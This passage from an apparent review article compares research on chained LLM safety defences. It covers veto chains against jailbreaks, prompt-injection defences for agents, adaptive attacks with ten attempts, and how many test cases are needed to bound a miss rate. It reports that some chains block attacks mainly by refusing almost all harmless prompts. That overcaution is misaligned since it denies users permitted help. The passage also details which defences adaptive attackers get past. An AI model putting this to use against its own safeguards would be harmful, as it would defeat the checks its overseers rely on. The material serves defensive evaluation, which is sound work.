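Alotaibi and Ahmed connected the safeguards as a veto chain and attacked it directly. They compared the attack's success rate with the rate predicted from the separate tests, which was the share of requests that had succeeded against every safeguard in the chain.

| Chain on Vicuna | Predicted from its parts | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
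| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Improbable-text filter and unusual-token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Unusual-token statistic and vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

With the guard model in the chain, too few attacks succeed for the test to distinguish the three figures. Without it, the six-stage chain let through 10 percentage points more attacks than predicted, but 7 points fewer than its best single stage. The product rule, which multiplies the six miss rates, gives about 14%, much further off than the prediction.

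No pair beat its stronger member, and three did slightly worse. A veto chain can't miss more than its best stage when both face the same responses, but here each arrangement faced different responses, found by a fresh attack search. Differences of up to 3 points could easily be chance.

Interactions between the safeguards can't fully explain the gap between prediction and measurement, although the researchers attribute the gap to them. The improbable-text filter and the unusual-token statistic did almost nothing to the first attack, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the prediction for that pair was also 7 points too low.

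Luck in the attack probably explains much of the gap. A search that usually succeeds on a request will sometimes fail, and the prediction counts the request as safe if any one of the searches failed. Two runs against the undefended model show how large this effect is. Each succeeds on 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that both succeed on only about 67%. The prediction is roughly the same for the pairs of safeguards that barely hindered the attack. With six searches, at least one is more likely to fail by luck, so the prediction falls further. Attacking each stage separately would therefore make a chain look safer than it is, even if the stages never affected one another.

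Luck can't explain the excess false refusals, because nobody had to search for the harmless prompts. The seven-stage chain refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with the 60 predicted from the separate tests, and the result was the same in all three repeats. Without the guard model, the chain refused 82, compared with a predicted 56. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, the full chain refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%. Vicuna alone refused 16%.

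On Llama-2, none of the 300 attack attempts got past the seven-stage chain. But the chain also refused all 500 harmless prompts, and a chain that refuses everything will block every attack. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the rate with the refusal prompt alone was 5.3%.

Both models are small and old by current standards, each attack used a single prompt rather than a conversation, and a different order of stages could give different results. The exact gaps may not carry over to a modern chatbot, but the bias from luck probably will, because it arises whenever someone combines results from separate, imperfect searches.

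### How stages get in each other's way

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced such interactions step by step in AI agents. They compared an undefended agent with 65 arrangements of one to four defences against prompt injections hidden in outside content. One four-stage chain stopped every attack in a fixed set but completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended agent.

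The researchers examined all 38 failures. In 6 cases, one of the defences failed in the same way when run alone. In 30, the failure appeared only when defences ran together. The other 2 cases were unclear.

In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added markers to text from outside, and the next removed anything that looked like an instruction but skipped text shorter than eight characters. The second defence would have skipped the seven-character title, but the markers made it long enough to process, so the defence deleted "Help" and the agent wrote only "me". Both defences worked as intended, and swapping their order fixed the problem.

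In the four-stage chain, recording where cleaned text came from raised the number of completed tasks from 2 to 14 without letting any of the fixed attacks through. Repairs like this can recover some of a chain's lost usefulness, but developers have to run the assembled chain on harmless tasks to notice the loss.

The extra stages also added little security. Chen and colleagues tested a chain of two defences, which completed 31 of the 40 tasks and let through 0.4% of the fixed attacks. When they tailored attacks to each complete chain, the success rate was 8% against both the two-stage and four-stage chains. The four-stage chain blocked every fixed attack at least partly because its agent hardly did anything.

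Some faults appear only when components are combined. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' stored memories, wrapping four defences around one another cut one component off from the memory store, and it crashed on every question. The crashes alerted the researchers, who fixed the fault. If the component had failed silently, the results could have looked valid.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report more favourable results from combining defences. From 15 defences, they selected three combinations that reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 87% to 97%. On two newer small models, from OpenAI and Google, the reductions were between 85% and 100%. The protected models rejected a moderate share of harmless but risky-looking prompts, between 1.2% and 8%.

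Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against models without defences, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that work well against a particular defence. They also picked the best defences for each position separately before combining them, and note that defences in different positions may interact. Their results are good evidence that a well-chosen chain stops many known attacks, but weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker who tailors attacks to the chain itself.

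### Fixed prompts and ten attempts

Bayoumi and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts. After abandoning the gate that had cleared so many harmful prompts, they built a chain that treats every request the same way. It wraps the user's message in the same markers as before and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The same model then judges whether its answer is harmful, seeing only the answer and not the conversation. If the answer is judged harmful, the chain replaces it with a refusal.

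They tested this layered defence on the 300 HarmBench requests in two ways. In the fixed test, each request came as one prompt written in advance. In the adaptive test, an attacking model could revise its prompt up to ten times per request. These are the percentages of requests on which the attack succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
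|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Reminder only | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Markers only | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered defence | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defence on Qwen stops about nine in ten fixed prompts, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeds on almost half of the requests. More attempts would probably raise that share.

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning why earlier ones failed. On a sample of 100 requests, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11, an attacker who retried without seeing the protected Qwen model's replies succeeded on 41, and one who saw them succeeded on 48. Making refusals less informative would therefore not help much.

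If each of the ten attempts had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 64% of requests instead of 45%. The attempts are not independent, probably because some requests are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed several times on the same request is likely to keep failing.

The fixed test can even favour the weaker defence. On Llama, the markers looked about as good as the reminder when each request came as a single prompt. With ten attempts, the attacker got past the markers almost twice as often as it got past the reminder.

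The layered defence's advantage over a single input defence came mostly from checking the response. On the fixed prompts for Qwen, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time with markers alone, 18.3% with markers and the reminder, and 9.7% with the response check added. The input measures together had a larger effect than the check, lowering the rate from 34.0% with no defence to 18.3%. On Llama, the check lowered the rate only from 6.0% to 4.0%.

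Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a second input defence adds little because both rely on the model obeying an extra instruction. They report that 73% of the requests that beat the markers on Qwen under repeated attack also beat the reminder. But the attacker beat the reminder on 60% of all requests, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the two defences were independent. The remaining difference may arise because some requests get past either defence more easily. The fall from 18.3% to 9.7% is stronger evidence for the response check.

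The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, including refusals by the model itself. Only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama came from the response check. The input measures caused most of the extra refusals, so a version with a lighter input defence might keep much of the protection while refusing fewer harmless requests.

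It isn't clear that the full design is worth using on Llama. Its success rate under repeated attack was 4.7 points lower than with the reminder alone, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), and it refused slightly more harmless prompts. Because the protected model checks its own answers, the design works only as well as that model recognises harm. A company would have to test the design on the model it plans to use.

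Tests on agents show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences on Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Alotaibi and Ahmed, citing McKenzie and colleagues (2026), note that researchers have also defeated whole pipelines stage by stage.

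### How many harmful cases a test needs

A chain that stops every attack in a test may still miss some in use. If its miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability that it misses none of *n* harmful cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small *p*, the solution is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

If a chain misses none of 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Drug safety specialists use this calculation, called the "rule of 3", for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

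Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests of AI systems:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that a chain misses fewer than one harmful response in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmful cases. Smaller tests often find no misses by luck. A chain with a true miss rate of 0.1% would catch every case in a 520-case test 59% of the time.

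If the chain misses one case, the company needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. It can't just fix that miss and rerun the same test, because a clean result on cases the developers have already corrected for is weak evidence of how the chain will handle new ones.

Testing the stages separately takes fewer cases than testing the whole chain, but it provides almost no evidence about how often all the stages fail together. Ruling out a miss rate above 10% takes only about 30 cases per stage, so a company could test three stages with 90 cases and multiply the results to get 0.1%. That calculation again assumes that the stages fail independently.

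The cases also have to be independent. Test sets often contain several wordings of the same request, and a chain that stops one will probably stop the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*

where *k* is the number of wordings per request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 10 wordings each and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are worth only about 1,580 independent cases. The correction is approximate, but it shows that even a weak correlation can nearly double the number of prompts needed.

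An adaptive attack counts as one case, however many prompts it involves. As Kaur explains, an expert who sends 100 prompts and bases each on the last has run one trial. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, the ten attempts on each request also count as one case. A bug bounty with hundreds of thousands of queries may contain only a few hundred independent attacks.

A clean result also means little if the attack was weak, so Kaur recommends running the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable. The seven-stage chain on Llama-2 let through none of 300 attacks, which by the rule would put its miss rate below 1%. But only about 15% of attacks on Llama-2 succeeded without safeguards, so on average the chain had only 44 of the 300 to stop. For attacks that would otherwise succeed, the upper bound on the miss rate is closer to 7%, and higher still because the 300 attempts covered only 100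 different requests.

As with the first stage of a cascade, ordinary traffic contains too few harmful cases for such a test. If 100 responses in a million are harmful, collecting 3,000 harmful cases would take about 30 million responses. Companies therefore have to write or generate most of the cases, and the bound then holds only for attacks like those. For example, testing even 3,000 cases of the first attack on Vicuna would not show that the guard model misses 19% of cases under the second.
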